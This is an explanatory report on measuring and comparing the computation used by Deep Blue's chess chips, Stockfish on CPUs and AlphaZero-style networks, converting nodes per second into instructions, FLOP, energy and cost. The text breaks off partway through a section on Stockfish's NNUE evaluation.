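# Converting Deep Blue, CPU chess engines and TPU-based networks into common units of compute

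## What nodes, operations, energy and money measure

A chess program chooses a move by examining many positions that could arise later in the game, and programmers usually measure its speed in positions per second. That figure is hard to compare across programs that use different hardware and methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched mainly on chips that IBM had built only for chess. Stockfish, a free, open-source program, runs on ordinary processors. DeepMind's AlphaZero evaluates positions with a large neural network on TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural-network arithmetic. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Stockfish searched 875 times as many positions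 per second, but it did not do 875 times as much computing, because AlphaZero does far more arithmetic per position.

Converting the speeds of Deep Blue, CPU chess engines and TPU-based networks into common units (processor instructions, arithmetic operations, joules or dollars) makes the machines comparable, but every step requires an assumption. The conversions matter most to people who want to know how much of the progress in computer chess came from better programs and how much from faster hardware.

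### How a chess program works

Most chess programs descend from a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, divides it into three parts. A move generator produces the moves available in a position. An evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. The search control plays moves out on an internal board, collects the scores of the positions it reaches, and carries them back to the position on the real board by a rule called minimax. Minimax assumes that each side plays its best move, so it takes the highest score where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is.

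The positions form a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every move. Each position a program visits is a node, and each move by one player adds a level, or ply. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴⁷, so no program can follow every line to the end of the game, and it has to evaluate positions partway through. Older-style programs do this with a weighted sum, c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ, where each f measures a feature such as material, mobility or king safety, and each c is the weight programmers assign to it. This sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so programs search past their normal depth through captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet. According to Hsu, this "quiescence search" usually takes up at least half of a program's computation, so a large share of the work lies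 beyond the depth the program reports.

Deep Blue and Stockfish both use alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as minimax while skipping much of the tree. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering a second. If the first reply it examines lets the opponent win its queen for nothing, the second move is worse than the first, and the program can ignore all the other replies. In a tree with w moves at every node and a depth of d plies, minimax has to score w^d final positions. Alpha-beta saves nothing if the moves are in the worst order, but if it always tries the best move first and d is even, it scores only 2w^(d/2) − 1 positions. For w = 10 and d = 6, that is 1,999 positions instead of 1,000,000.

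A typical chess position offers some 30 to 40 moves. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, estimates that alpha-beta cutoffs alone reduce the effective branching factor, the multiple by which the tree grows with each extra ply, to about 6. Later techniques, which search unpromising moves to a smaller depth, bring it under 2. Over ten plies, a branching factor of 35 gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions, a factor of 6 gives about 60 million, and a factor of 2 gives about a thousand. The last figure somewhat overstates the newer programs' advantage, since their ten-ply searches no longer cover every line to that depth. Still, much of the improvement in chess software comes from needing fewer nodes, which a speed in nodes per second does not measure.

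Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero uses, grows its tree one node at a time. Plaat describes four steps that the program repeats until its time runs out. It selects a path down the existing tree, adds a new position, plays a quick game from there, and passes the result back up the path. A common selection rule picks the move j with the largest wⱼ/nⱼ + C√(ln n / nⱼ), where wⱼ is the number of wins after that move, nⱼ the number of visits to it, and n the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours moves that have done well, the second favours moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant C sets the balance between them.

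AlphaZero evaluates each new position with its network instead of playing quick games. The network gives a value for the position and a probability for every move, and the probabilities guide later selections. The search then averages the values in each part of the tree. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a network because its errors tend to cancel over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the root. As a result, AlphaZero needs few nodes (only 800 simulations per move in its training games), but evaluating them takes a large network. The same contrast holds today between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small network designed for ordinary processors. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) describe Stockfish's network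 as having four layers and Leela's as deep, and they ran Leela's on a graphics processor.

### Counting nodes

Nodes per second would be an awkward unit even if every node took the same amount of computation, because programs count nodes by different rules. For this reason, the Chessprogramming wiki's *Nodes per Second* warns against using it to compare different engines. Some programs add one to the counter when they call the search function, others when they evaluate a position or make a move on the internal board. According to the wiki, each method distorts the count differently. Counting evaluations, for instance, gives a figure that depends on whether the program evaluates positions throughout the tree or only in the quiescence search. In the forum thread *searching*, the engine programmer H. G. Muller considers it most common to count every call to the search function, regardless of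 what the call does. Often a call does very little because a stored result lets it return immediately.

Leela's counter uses a different measure, playouts per second, which includes positions whose evaluation the program already holds in memory, according to a definition quoted by a user in the forum thread *TCEC Question* (2020). Another user had noticed that Stockfish was showing more than 2,000 times Leela's figure in a tournament. Although that ratio matches the two displays, it is nearly useless for comparing how much computing the engines did.

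Engines also differ in how much work they do at each node. ChessBase's *Engine calculation* describes some engines as having "thin" nodes, which they search quickly because they do little evaluation at each one. In early 1997, a low clock speed and a hardware bug slowed one of Hsu's Deep Blue chips to roughly the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The chip still won all ten games it played against two of the leading commercial programs. Ten games is a small sample, but winning all of them at equal speed is hard to attribute to luck. Jon Mike's *Leela vs Stockfish* (2019) limited Leela to one node per move, so that it played its network's first choice, and allowed Stockfish 10 to search 750 nodes per move. Leela scored 48.5 points out of 53. This was a hobbyist's test, and Stockfish searches 750 nodes in a tiny fraction of a second, so the ratio should not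 be applied to tournament play.

### From nodes to operations

An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as to add two numbers, compare them, or fetch one from memory. Older sources often rate computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a figure that usually comes from a benchmark rather than a direct count. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is narrower. Our World in Data (2025) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, which computers use to represent fractions and very large values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

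Neural network computation consists largely of multiplications followed by additions, and processors often perform each pair as one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the pair as two FLOP, as chip makers generally do. Some measuring tools count it as one, so comparing figures from different sources can introduce an unnoticed factor-of-two error.

Integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, cause a larger problem. Traditional chess programs rely on them almost entirely. Regan describes how programs store the board as 64-bit integers and update a rook's possible moves with a subtraction and a logical "and", in two machine cycles. A strict FLOP count for such a program would be near zero, so people often report integer operations as if they were FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents Epoch's database of AI models, does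 this openly for some older systems and makes no adjustment for numerical precision. The convention is workable, but it counts an 8-bit integer addition the same as a 32-bit floating-point addition, which needs much more circuitry.

With a unit chosen, the conversion itself is a single multiplication:

operations per second = nodes per second × operations per node

The program displays nodes per second, but operations per node must be estimated, and any error in that estimate changes the total by the same proportion. For an ordinary processor, dividing clock speed by nodes per second gives a starting point. A single core that runs at 3 billion cycles per second and visits 1 million nodes per second spends 3,000 cycles on each node. Converting cycles into instructions requires assuming how many instructions the core completes per cycle. For a neural network, one can add up the multiplications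 and additions in its layers.

Another way to estimate compute is from hardware specifications, but these give the peak rate, which a chip would reach only if every part of it were always busy. The sustained rate is what the chip achieves in use. Hsu called Deep Blue's peak its "guaranteed not to exceed" speed, and its sustained speed was about a fifth of that. Epoch AI measured utilization, the sustained rate divided by the peak, at between 0.3 and 0.75 for most of the neural networks it tested on graphics processors. Comparing one machine's peak rate with another's sustained rate can therefore make one of two equally fast machines look several times faster.

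A comparison also needs to separate rates from totals. The compute used for one move is the rate multiplied by the seconds spent on that move. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues calculate the total for a training run in a similar way, as time × number of processing units × peak FLOP/s × utilization. Unlike the compute for a move, training compute is used once, before the first game. AlphaZero played Stockfish on 4 TPUs, but DeepMind had used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games and another 64, of a newer generation, to train the network. Figures per second or per move don't include that training compute, and spreading it over games requires choosing how many games the program will play.

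### Energy and money

A joule is one watt for one second, so the energy per node in joules is the power draw in watts divided by nodes per second. Measuring energy avoids having to define an operation. The result depends on whether power is measured for the chip alone or for the whole computer, which draws more. It also depends on the age of the hardware, since the same program will use fewer joules on a newer processor.

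A dollar figure combines even more factors. It can be the purchase price spread over a machine's working life, the hourly rent in a data centre, or the electricity bill alone, and all three change from year to year. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy had fallen tenfold, while entrants in a public contest with the same accuracy target had cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The two comparisons start from different baselines, but most of the gap arises because the dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better utilization. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the effect of hardware, measured as FLOP per dollar, from that of the algorithm, measured as performance per FLOP.

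### Three questions behind one number

Even with the units settled, "how much computing did Deep Blue do?" can mean three things.

One way to measure compute is by what the hardware physically did. For a chess chip, the natural units are clock cycles and switching circuits, and Hsu gives an average of about ten cycles per position.

The work of Deep Blue's chess chip can be expressed as an instruction equivalent, the number of instructions a general-purpose computer would need to imitate it. Hsu put this at up to 40,000 instructions for one position. The number can be this high because a custom circuit performs many operations at once in each cycle. But the instruction equivalent can overstate the useful work. The chip's move generator computes all the moves in parallel to deliver one of them, which Hsu says would be unacceptable in software, so a sensible programmer would not reproduce that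 method.

A conversion can also estimate how much compute a different program would need to play as well, which may be far less. Regan reports an experiment in which a chess engine on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster. Counting the older machine's operations, or those needed to imitate it, would not show that a newer program could play better with much less compute.

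### The gain at equal strength

The Elo scale measures how well chess players play relative to each other, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A player rated x points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the points, which is half at equal ratings and about 76% at a difference of 200.

The algorithmic efficiency gain is the compute that an old program needs divided by the compute that a new one needs for the same rating. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) applies the idea both to training a model and to running it; for chess, the running cost is the compute spent on a move. If N is the number of nodes per move and c the cost of one node, each program needs N × c, and the gain splits into two ratios:

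gain = (N_old ÷ N_new) × (c_old ÷ c_new)

The ratio of nodes is the same whatever the unit. The choice of unit affects only c, the operations, energy or money used per node. Measuring in nodes sets c to 1 for both programs, so the second ratio, between their values of c, is 1 and doesn't affect the result.

Hernandez and Brown split their own results in the same way. The image classifier GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the training data than its predecessor AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, but each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations. Total training operations therefore fell by a factor of 4.3 (the rounded figures give 4.2), whereas counting only passes would give a factor of 11.

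In chess the two ratios can differ much more. In a hypothetical case, two programs play equally well when each has 100 seconds per move. The old one runs on a 100-watt processor that rents for $0.36 an hour, and the new one runs on a 50-watt accelerator that rents for $1.80 an hour.

| Per move | Old program | New program | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
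| Operations per node | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Operations | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| Joules | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Dollars of rent | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The new program is a thousand times more efficient than the old one when measured in nodes, but ten times less efficient when measured in operations. It uses half the energy and costs five times as much to run. All four comparisons are correct, but the energy and cost figures depend on the hardware as much as the software.

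The result also depends on the playing strength at which one makes the comparison. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) criticizes Hernandez and Brown's method on the grounds that a low performance threshold tends to understate progress. The same objection applies to chess. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more Elo from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the number of nodes Stockfish needs to keep up should grow faster than the number AlphaZero searches. A gain measured at a minute per move should therefore be larger than one measured at a tenth of a second.

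## Deep Blue's 480 chess chips in instructions and in FLOP/s

The Deep Blue that beat Kasparov in May 1997 was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 480 chess chips attached. The supercomputer was a set of workstation processors on a fast switching network. Thirty of them served as hosts, and each host controlled 16 chips, eight on each of two plug-in cards. Hsu gives the speed of one chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty and corresponded with Hsu, explains in a forum message, *Re* (Hyatt, 2001), that the speeds varied because about half the chips ran at 20 million clock cycles per second and the rest at 24 million. At an average of 2.2 million positions per second, 480 chips that were always busy would search 1.06 billion positions per second, which Hsu rounds to one billion. They sustained about 200 million positions per second.

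In a typical 12-ply search, one host searched the first four plies in software and produced about a thousand positions. All 30 hosts then searched four plies further, which multiplied the number of positions by another thousand. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search beyond them. The hosts visited less than 1% of the positions, although they controlled two-thirds of the depth and could follow forcing lines to about 40 plies. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue would search 36 billion positions in a three-minute move. Hsu's figure is close to 40 billion.

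This division of labour simplifies the conversion because the hosts' share is small enough to ignore. The 30 hosts each ran at 120 million cycles per second, or 3.6 billion in total, while the chips did work equivalent to hundreds of billions or trillions of instructions per second. For practical purposes, Deep Blue's computing is the work one chip did for one position, repeated billions of times.

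### Ten cycles per position

A chip running at 25 million clock cycles per second and averaging ten cycles per position searched 2.5 million positions per second, the top of Hsu's range. An ordinary processor needs hundreds or thousands of cycles per position, largely because it performs in sequence the operations that the chip's circuits performed in parallel.

The move generator, the clearest case, was an 8 × 8 grid of circuits, one per square, wired together according to the ways the pieces move. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sent signals along the lines it attacked. Each square that held an enemy piece and received a signal then sent its own, with higher priority for more valuable pieces, and an arbitration circuit picked the most valuable victim. The victim's square then sent signals in reverse, as if it held a piece that could move in every possible way, to reach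 all the pieces able to capture it. The same arbitration circuit picked the least valuable of these attackers, and the victim and attacker together defined the move.

According to *Deep Blue chip talk*, Fotland's (1998) notes on a lecture Hsu gave that August, generating a move took two cycles. Alpha-beta search saves the most work when it tries the best move first, and capturing the most valuable victim with the least valuable attacker is a decent guess at the best move. Generating moves in this order took no extra time.

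Hsu describes other cases where the better choice in hardware was the opposite of a programmer's usual one. After trying a move in a position, the chip had to avoid generating it again. Belle, a chess machine that Bell Laboratories built in the 1970s and 1980s, stored a record of the squares it had already dealt with. Deep Blue's chip recomputed this record each time from the last move it had searched. In software, recomputing the record takes longer than fetching it, but in the chip it took no more time and used less space.

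Detecting repeated positions is similar. A program usually looks the position up in a table, which takes about the same time regardless of the game's length. The chip instead compared the current position with each of the last 32. This is slower in theory, but each comparison took only as long as a signal takes to pass through a logic gate. The circuit could also detect a position that was about to repeat, which the usual software method cannot do.

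The fast part of the chip's evaluation took one cycle and covered the terms with the largest values, such as the worth of each piece on its square and whether a pawn could outrun the enemy king. The slow part took 11 cycles to read the board one file at a time, pass the results through more than 40 small memories and add them up. It scored subtler features, including king safety, pins and pawn structure, and took up nearly half of the chip's core.

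At realistic search depths only about 15% of positions needed the slow part, so it added an average of 0.15 × 11, or about 1.7, cycles per position. *Deep Blue--Part III* (Price, 1998), a newsgroup report of a lecture and conversation with Hsu, gives 20% of positions and eight cycles, for an average of 1.6.

The chip seldom needed the slow evaluation because a search that tries every move reaches many absurd positions. In a typical 12-ply search, 60% to 90% of the final positions are more than a pawn away from the expected balance, and the fast evaluation was usually enough for these. To decide whether the slow evaluation could still change the outcome, the chip kept a running estimate of its value based on recent results, which differ little between closely related positions.

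### From positions to instructions

Hsu's conversion takes two multiplications. The first gives the speed of one chip, using his estimate of up to 40,000 instructions per position:

2.5 million positions per second × 40,000 instructions = 100 billion instructions per second

At the same 40,000 instructions per position, the whole machine's peak of one billion positions per second is equivalent to 40 trillion instructions per second, and its sustained rate of 200 million is equivalent to 8 trillion. Each chip took ten cycles per position, so by this conversion each chip cycle is equivalent to 4,000 instructions.

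Both inputs have other published values. The team's own account, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), reports an average of 126 million positions per second in the match, for searches longer than one minute. That lowers the estimate from 8 trillion to 5 trillion instructions per second. The number of instructions per position varies more. The slides for Hsu's 1998 lecture, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, rate one chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions per second. Dividing by 2.5 million positions per second gives 10,000 to 40,000 instructions per position. Fotland, who was in the audience, wrote down only the low end, 10,000.

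Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) gave an earlier and still lower estimate in *Deep Blue System Overview*. They expected the first version of the chip to search 3 to 5 million positions per second, and assumed 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position. On that basis they equated one chip with a computer of 10,000 MIPS, or 10 billion instructions per second.

Multiplying each factor by each speed gives the following, in trillions of instructions per second:

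| Instructions per position | At 1 billion positions per second (peak) | At 200 million (sustained) | At 126 million (match average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000–3,000 | 2–3 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.25–0.38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 40,000 | 40 | 8 | 5.0 |

The largest entry is 160 times the smallest. Without the peak column, the ratio is still 32, mostly because of the instruction factor.

Part of the rise from 2,000 to 40,000 may reflect a real increase in work per position, since the 1997 chip had about 1.5 million transistors, against roughly one million in the 1995 version, and the team spent much of the year before the rematch adding chess knowledge. But the two papers describe the slow evaluation in nearly the same words, with the same stages and list of features, and in both about 15% of positions need it. Those descriptions offer little support for a thirteen- to twentyfold increase. None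 of the three estimates includes an instruction count that a reader could check, so they are better treated as an expert's judgement at different times than as measurements.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that Deep Blue's chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, or 3 trillion instructions per second. He used this figure to support an estimate that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth.

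Moravec does not derive his figure of 3 million MIPS. Dividing it by 200 million positions per second gives 15,000 instructions per position. The match average speed gives about 24,000, and the peak speed gives 3,000. The first two results fall inside the range Hsu gave in 1998, and the third is the top of the 1995 range. Because several combinations of speed and range fit, the agreement between Moravec's figure and Hsu's is weak evidence for either.

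### What "up to" leaves open

In the 1999 article, Hsu says that a position requires "up to" 40,000 instructions, but a few paragraphs later he assumes an average of 40,000 to get the 40 trillion figure. The number cannot be both the maximum and the average if the work per position varied much, and the slow evaluation suggests that it varied a great deal.

Suppose that a position with slow evaluation takes 40,000 instructions and any other position takes 5,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 15% of positions need slow evaluation, the average is 0.15 × 40,000 + 0.85 × 5,000 = 10,250. For the average to reach 40,000, each position with slow evaluation would have to take about 238,000. If 40,000 is a maximum, an average near 10,000 is much more believable, and it agrees with the low end of Hsu's slides. Deep Blue's match average would then be 1.3 trillion instructions per second,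 about a sixth of the 8 trillion that Hsu published.

The word "equivalent" is also imprecise. A program could imitate the chip signal by signal, as the team did before the chip existed. Hsu (1995) reports in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC* that the simulated chip searched about one position per second. If the simulating computer completed 100 million instructions per second, a round guess for a workstation of that period, each position took 100 million instructions. That is 2,500 times Hsu's highest estimate, because a simulation reproduces the circuits as well as the chess. A program could also return the same moves and scores by whatever method takes the fewest instructions. Hsu's figures are presumably closer to this second kind of program, but he does not say how much of the chip's wasteful parallel work he converted into instructions and how much he replaced with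 a programmer's shortcuts.

Most chess programmers in 1997 chose not to compute the same things as Deep Blue's chips. PC programmers had concluded that a small evaluation and a deeper search won more games than a thorough evaluation would. Hsu's slowed test chip ran at 7% to 14% of its normal speed, or 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second, which roughly matched the speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. That program therefore spent only about 500 to 1,300 cycles on each position. According to Hsu, one of the chip's move-generation modes, which it used to discard irrelevant moves near the end of the search, would have taken too much computation in a purely software program.

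At least one PC program was an exception. Chess System Tal, which Price discussed with Hsu, searched about 3,000 positions per second. According to a reply to Price's report, its machine ran at 200 MHz, so the program used about 67,000 cycles per position, more than Hsu's highest figure for Deep Blue. Price recounts that Hsu found its treatment of king safety closer to Deep Blue's than that of other PC programs. A software author could therefore use tens of thousands of instructions per position, but only by accepting a very slow search. Deep Blue's chips could each do the same kind of evaluation at 2 million positions per second. An instruction equivalent measures how many instructions that work would have taken in software, whether or not any programmer would have chosen to use that many.

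### One slow chip against two PC programs

The ten test games of early 1997 are the best evidence of the value of the extra work per position. The chip played about five games each against Rebel and Genius, two leading commercial programs. It won all ten while searching at roughly a PC program's node rate, so Hsu concluded with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. This is supported by the Elo formula, which predicts that a player 200 points stronger scores 76% on average and, if draws were impossible, would win ten games in a row with probability 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%.

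A rating advantage can be converted into an advantage in nodes. Hsu and his colleagues cite experiments in which Belle, playing against other versions of itself, gained close to 100 points for each doubling of its speed at shallow depths. If the same rate applied to the PC programs, 200 points would equal two doublings, so one of Deep Blue's positions was worth at least four of theirs. The conversion is rough, since games between versions of one program may exaggerate the benefit of speed, but it is enough to show that the two kinds of node should not be treated as equal.

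The equality of speed is less certain than the score. Price reports that the team had halved the clock rate and switched off several search algorithms, which left the chip at 100,000 to 250,000 positions per second, probably two to five times as fast as Rebel. *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington* (brucemo, 1997), a newsgroup user's account of a talk by another member of the team, gives the chip's speed as 2 million positions per second, against PCs with 90 MHz Pentium processors in games of 10 to 30 minutes. Hyatt guessed in the same discussion that Rebel would search about 25,000 positions per second on such a PC. The chip would then have been 80 times as fast, and its ten wins would be weak evidence of the quality of its evaluation.

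Hyatt answered by quoting an email in which Hsu said the chip ran at a tenth of its normal speed, roughly as fast as the PC programs. Hsu's published article agrees with that email, and brucemo had conceded that the 2 million figure might come from other games, so the slower speed is better supported. Nobody outside the team can use the games to settle the question, since Hsu declined Price's request for the moves. He withheld them because he might one day compete with the same programs.

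Even at equal speed, the result partly reflects specific weaknesses in the PC programs, so it isn't a clean measure of computation per node. The chips and the PC programs played another 30 games, some with several chips, and the chips scored 38 points out of 40 overall. Hsu put this at 300 to 500 rating points but said the number had no bearing on real playing strength, because the chips repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in the commercial programs. Price gives two of Hsu's examples. In one game, Rebel allowed an exchange that left Deep Blue with two widely separated passed pawns, and it could not stop both. In another, Deep Blue gave up a rook for a pawn beside Rebel's king, and Rebel's evaluation still showed it two pawns ahead for several moves before collapsing. A programmer could have repaired such gaps with a few well-chosen rules, using far fewer than 40,000 instructions per position.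 The games justify a higher weight for Deep Blue's nodes, but not one proportional to its instruction equivalent.

### Idle chips or redundant positions

The conversion also depends on positions per second, and it is unclear what the chips were doing when the machine ran at a fifth of its peak or less. A parallel search loses speed because some chips sit idle and others search positions that a single chip would have skipped. These extra searches happen because alpha-beta search uses the result for one move to cut short the search of the next, and when many chips search different moves at the same time, some start before that result is available.

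Parallel efficiency, the speed-up over a single chip divided by the number of chips, combines both losses. Campbell and colleagues estimate from indirect evidence that it was about 8% in tactical positions and 12% in quiet ones. The 480 chips therefore completed a search about as fast as 38 to 58 chips would have without any losses.

The designers had hoped for a higher percentage. In 1995 they assumed 30% for a planned machine with 1,024 chips, and reported 50% to 80% for their existing software, which ran on far fewer chips. Even after the match, a listener at another of Campbell's lectures reported 25% to 30% in the discussion that brucemo started. These percentages may not refer to the same quantity or number of chips.

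If the match average of 126 million positions per second counts every position the chips searched, they worked at about 12% of their capacity of 1.06 billion. That is the top of the range for overall efficiency. Idle chips would then account for most of the loss, and at most about a third of the positions searched would be redundant.

Hyatt's message contains a very different interpretation. He recalled Hsu saying that the chips were busy about 70% of the time, which gives 480 × 2.2 million × 0.7, or about 740 million positions per second. He assumed that Hsu had reduced this to 200 million by leaving out positions that a single-processor search would not have visited. If so, almost three-quarters of the positions were redundant. At 40,000 instructions per position, the chips would have done the equivalent of 30 trillion instructions per second, of which only 8 trillion advanced the search.

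There is some precedent for such a discount in the 1995 paper, which multiplies the planned machine's raw speed by its parallel efficiency and calls the result the effective speed. But Hsu's later article gives 200 million positions per second simply as the sustained speed, alongside the peak speed, and says that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster.

The hosts were also a plausible bottleneck. In the 1995 design, a four-ply search took a chip about a millisecond, so a host had to start and collect 16,000 searches per second to keep 16 chips busy. At 120 million cycles per second, it had 7,500 cycles for each search. Those cycles also had to cover the host's own part of the search, including all the extensions that the team had kept out of the hardware. Idle chips are therefore the more likely explanation, and 126 million is the better figure for the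 work that Deep Blue's chips did in the match. Hyatt presented the discount as his own assumption, and he got the 70% figure second-hand.

### The 11.38 gigaflops

A much smaller figure, 11.38 gigaflops (billion FLOP per second), is widely quoted. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history site, says that the machine reached this speed by evaluating 200 million positions a second. The figure comes from a test unrelated to chess, although the page's wording suggests that it measures the computation used to evaluate those positions.

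The TOP500 is a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranked by Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a large system of linear equations with floating-point arithmetic. Its entry for Deep Blue, *SP P2SC 120 MHz*, lists 32 POWER2 SC processors at 120 MHz, a Linpack result of 11.38 gigaflops and a theoretical peak of 15.36 gigaflops. The machine ranked 259th in June 1997 and 388th that November.

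The peak of 15.36 billion FLOP per second is the product of 32 processors, 120 million cycles per second and 4 FLOP per cycle, so it excludes the 480 chess chips. The benchmark run solved a system of 19,500 equations. Solving n equations is usually counted as about two-thirds of n³ FLOP, which is 4.9 trillion here, so at 11.38 billion FLOP per second the run lasted about seven minutes.

The chess chips could not have contributed to Deep Blue's TOP500 result. They could not solve equations, and their arithmetic was on small whole numbers. The search control handled 16 bits at a time, and the tables of piece values held 10-bit entries. A comparison with another IBM machine confirms this. The same June list includes an SP with 256 of the same processors, rated at 83.37 gigaflops. That is 326 million FLOP per second for each processor, against 356 million in Deep Blue. The SP's slightly lower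 figure is expected, since a larger machine usually loses more time to communication.

The count of 32 processors, rather than Hsu's 30, probably reflects how the team arranged them. Price reports Hsu's explanation that each of the two cabinets held 16 processors, two of which worked together as one. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, gives 32 nodes and 512 chess chips, which works out to 16 chips per processor. The figures of 30 hosts and 480 chips come from Hsu, the designer himself, and the 7% difference hardly matters here.

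Hsu's 8 trillion operations per second is 703 times the Linpack result. The ratio depends on the same choices as before:

| Estimate of the chips' work | Instructions per second | Multiple of 11.38 gigaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million positions × 40,000 | 8 trillion | 703 |
| 126 million positions × 40,000 | 5.0 trillion | 443 |
| 200 million positions × 10,000 | 2 trillion | 176 |
| 126 million positions × 10,000 | 1.3 trillion | 111 |

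Even the lowest row is more than a hundred times IBM's figure. The two columns also have different units, since one counts hypothetical integer instructions and the other counts floating-point operations that the processors actually performed. Strictly, the chess chips ran at zero FLOP/s. Saying that Deep Blue ran at 8 teraflops treats instructions as floating-point operations, while the figure of 11.38 gigaflops leaves out the chips, which searched over 99% of the positions.

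The second mistake distorts a conversion more. Dividing 11.38 billion FLOP/s by 200 million positions per second combines the speed of the chess chips with the arithmetic of processors that mostly assigned them positions to search. The result, 57 FLOP per position, looks plausible for a very simple program, but it does not measure Deep Blue's operations per node.

In the caption to his chart *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, Moravec (1998) rates Deep Blue's chips at 3 million MIPS for chess and the machine's general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS. The chart ranks machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate them, and he notes that such a computer may need ten or more times the resources of a specialized one. However, a general-purpose computer can be reprogrammed for other tasks, while Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess.

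Moravec's figure of 1,000 MIPS for the processors looks too low as a literal count of instructions. They could do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, so 11.38 billion FLOP per second required at least 5,700 MIPS. His figure may be a benchmark rating for everyday programs, which rarely keep a processor as busy as Linpack does, or just an order-of-magnitude estimate. His two figures imply that the chips were 3,000 times as fast as the processors. With 5,700 MIPS in place of 1,000, the ratio drops to about 530.

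## Stockfish on ordinary processors in instructions per node

Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, so its instructions can be counted, whereas Hsu had to estimate how many instructions would reproduce a chess chip's work on one position because no processor ever ran them. Modern processors have counters for completed instructions, which the Linux tool perf can read. To measure instructions per node, one has the engine search a fixed list of positions to a fixed depth on one thread, then divides the instruction count by the number of nodes the engine reports. For example, a run of 600 billion instructions and 100 million nodes averages 6,000 instructions per node.

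Processors count clock cycles in the same way. In the forum thread *What is the Ideal Output for Understanding a Chess Engine?*, the programmer Gerd Isenberg calls cycles per node "a fine measure". Stockfish executes from under two to over three instructions per cycle, depending on the compiler, so there is no fixed rate for converting cycles per node to instructions per node.

The published instruction counts for Stockfish are totals for whole runs, without node counts. They come from SPEC CPU 2026, a suite of 52 processor benchmarks that the industry consortium SPEC (2026) released in May. According to SPEC's description, one of the benchmarks is an adapted copy of Stockfish 15. It is run three times on a single thread, each time to a nominal depth of 26 plies. The first run searches six positions with the hand-written "classical" evaluation. The second searches the same six with NNUE,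 Stockfish's small neural network, and the third searches five more with NNUE, including one from Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov.

*SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) reports these counts for the first two runs on an Intel i9-14900K at 5.7 billion cycles per second. The compiler, GCC, translates Stockfish's source code into instructions. Its basic setting uses only instructions that every 64-bit Intel or AMD processor has.

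| Evaluation | Compiler and setting | Instructions (billions) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | GCC 14, basic | 531.8 | 47 |
| Classical | GCC 14, basic plus bit counting | 453.9 | 44 |
| NNUE | GCC 14, basic | 1,342.1 | 77 |
| NNUE | GCC 15, basic | 1,015.3 | 49 |
| NNUE | GCC 14, all the processor's instructions | 446.8 | 32 |

The three NNUE rows describe the same search. SPEC checks each run's output, including the number of positions searched, against an expected result. Instructions per node therefore fell by a factor of three even though the nodes, source code and processor stayed the same.

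In the classical rows, the saving comes from a single instruction that counts the ones in a 64-bit number. Stockfish stores sets of squares as such numbers and often counts the squares in a set. Without the instruction, it calls a 21-instruction routine, and the extra instructions make up 15% of the total. The much larger saving in the NNUE rows depends on how the network calculates.

### How NNUE evaluates a position

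The first Stockfish network, from 2020, has a very wide first layer and three small ones. Each input indicates whether one side's king is on a particular square and a particular kind of non-king piece is on another. Multiplying 64 king squares by ten kinds of other piece (five for each colour) and 64 squares for that piece gives 40,960 inputs. The network uses this set of inputs twice, once relative to each king.

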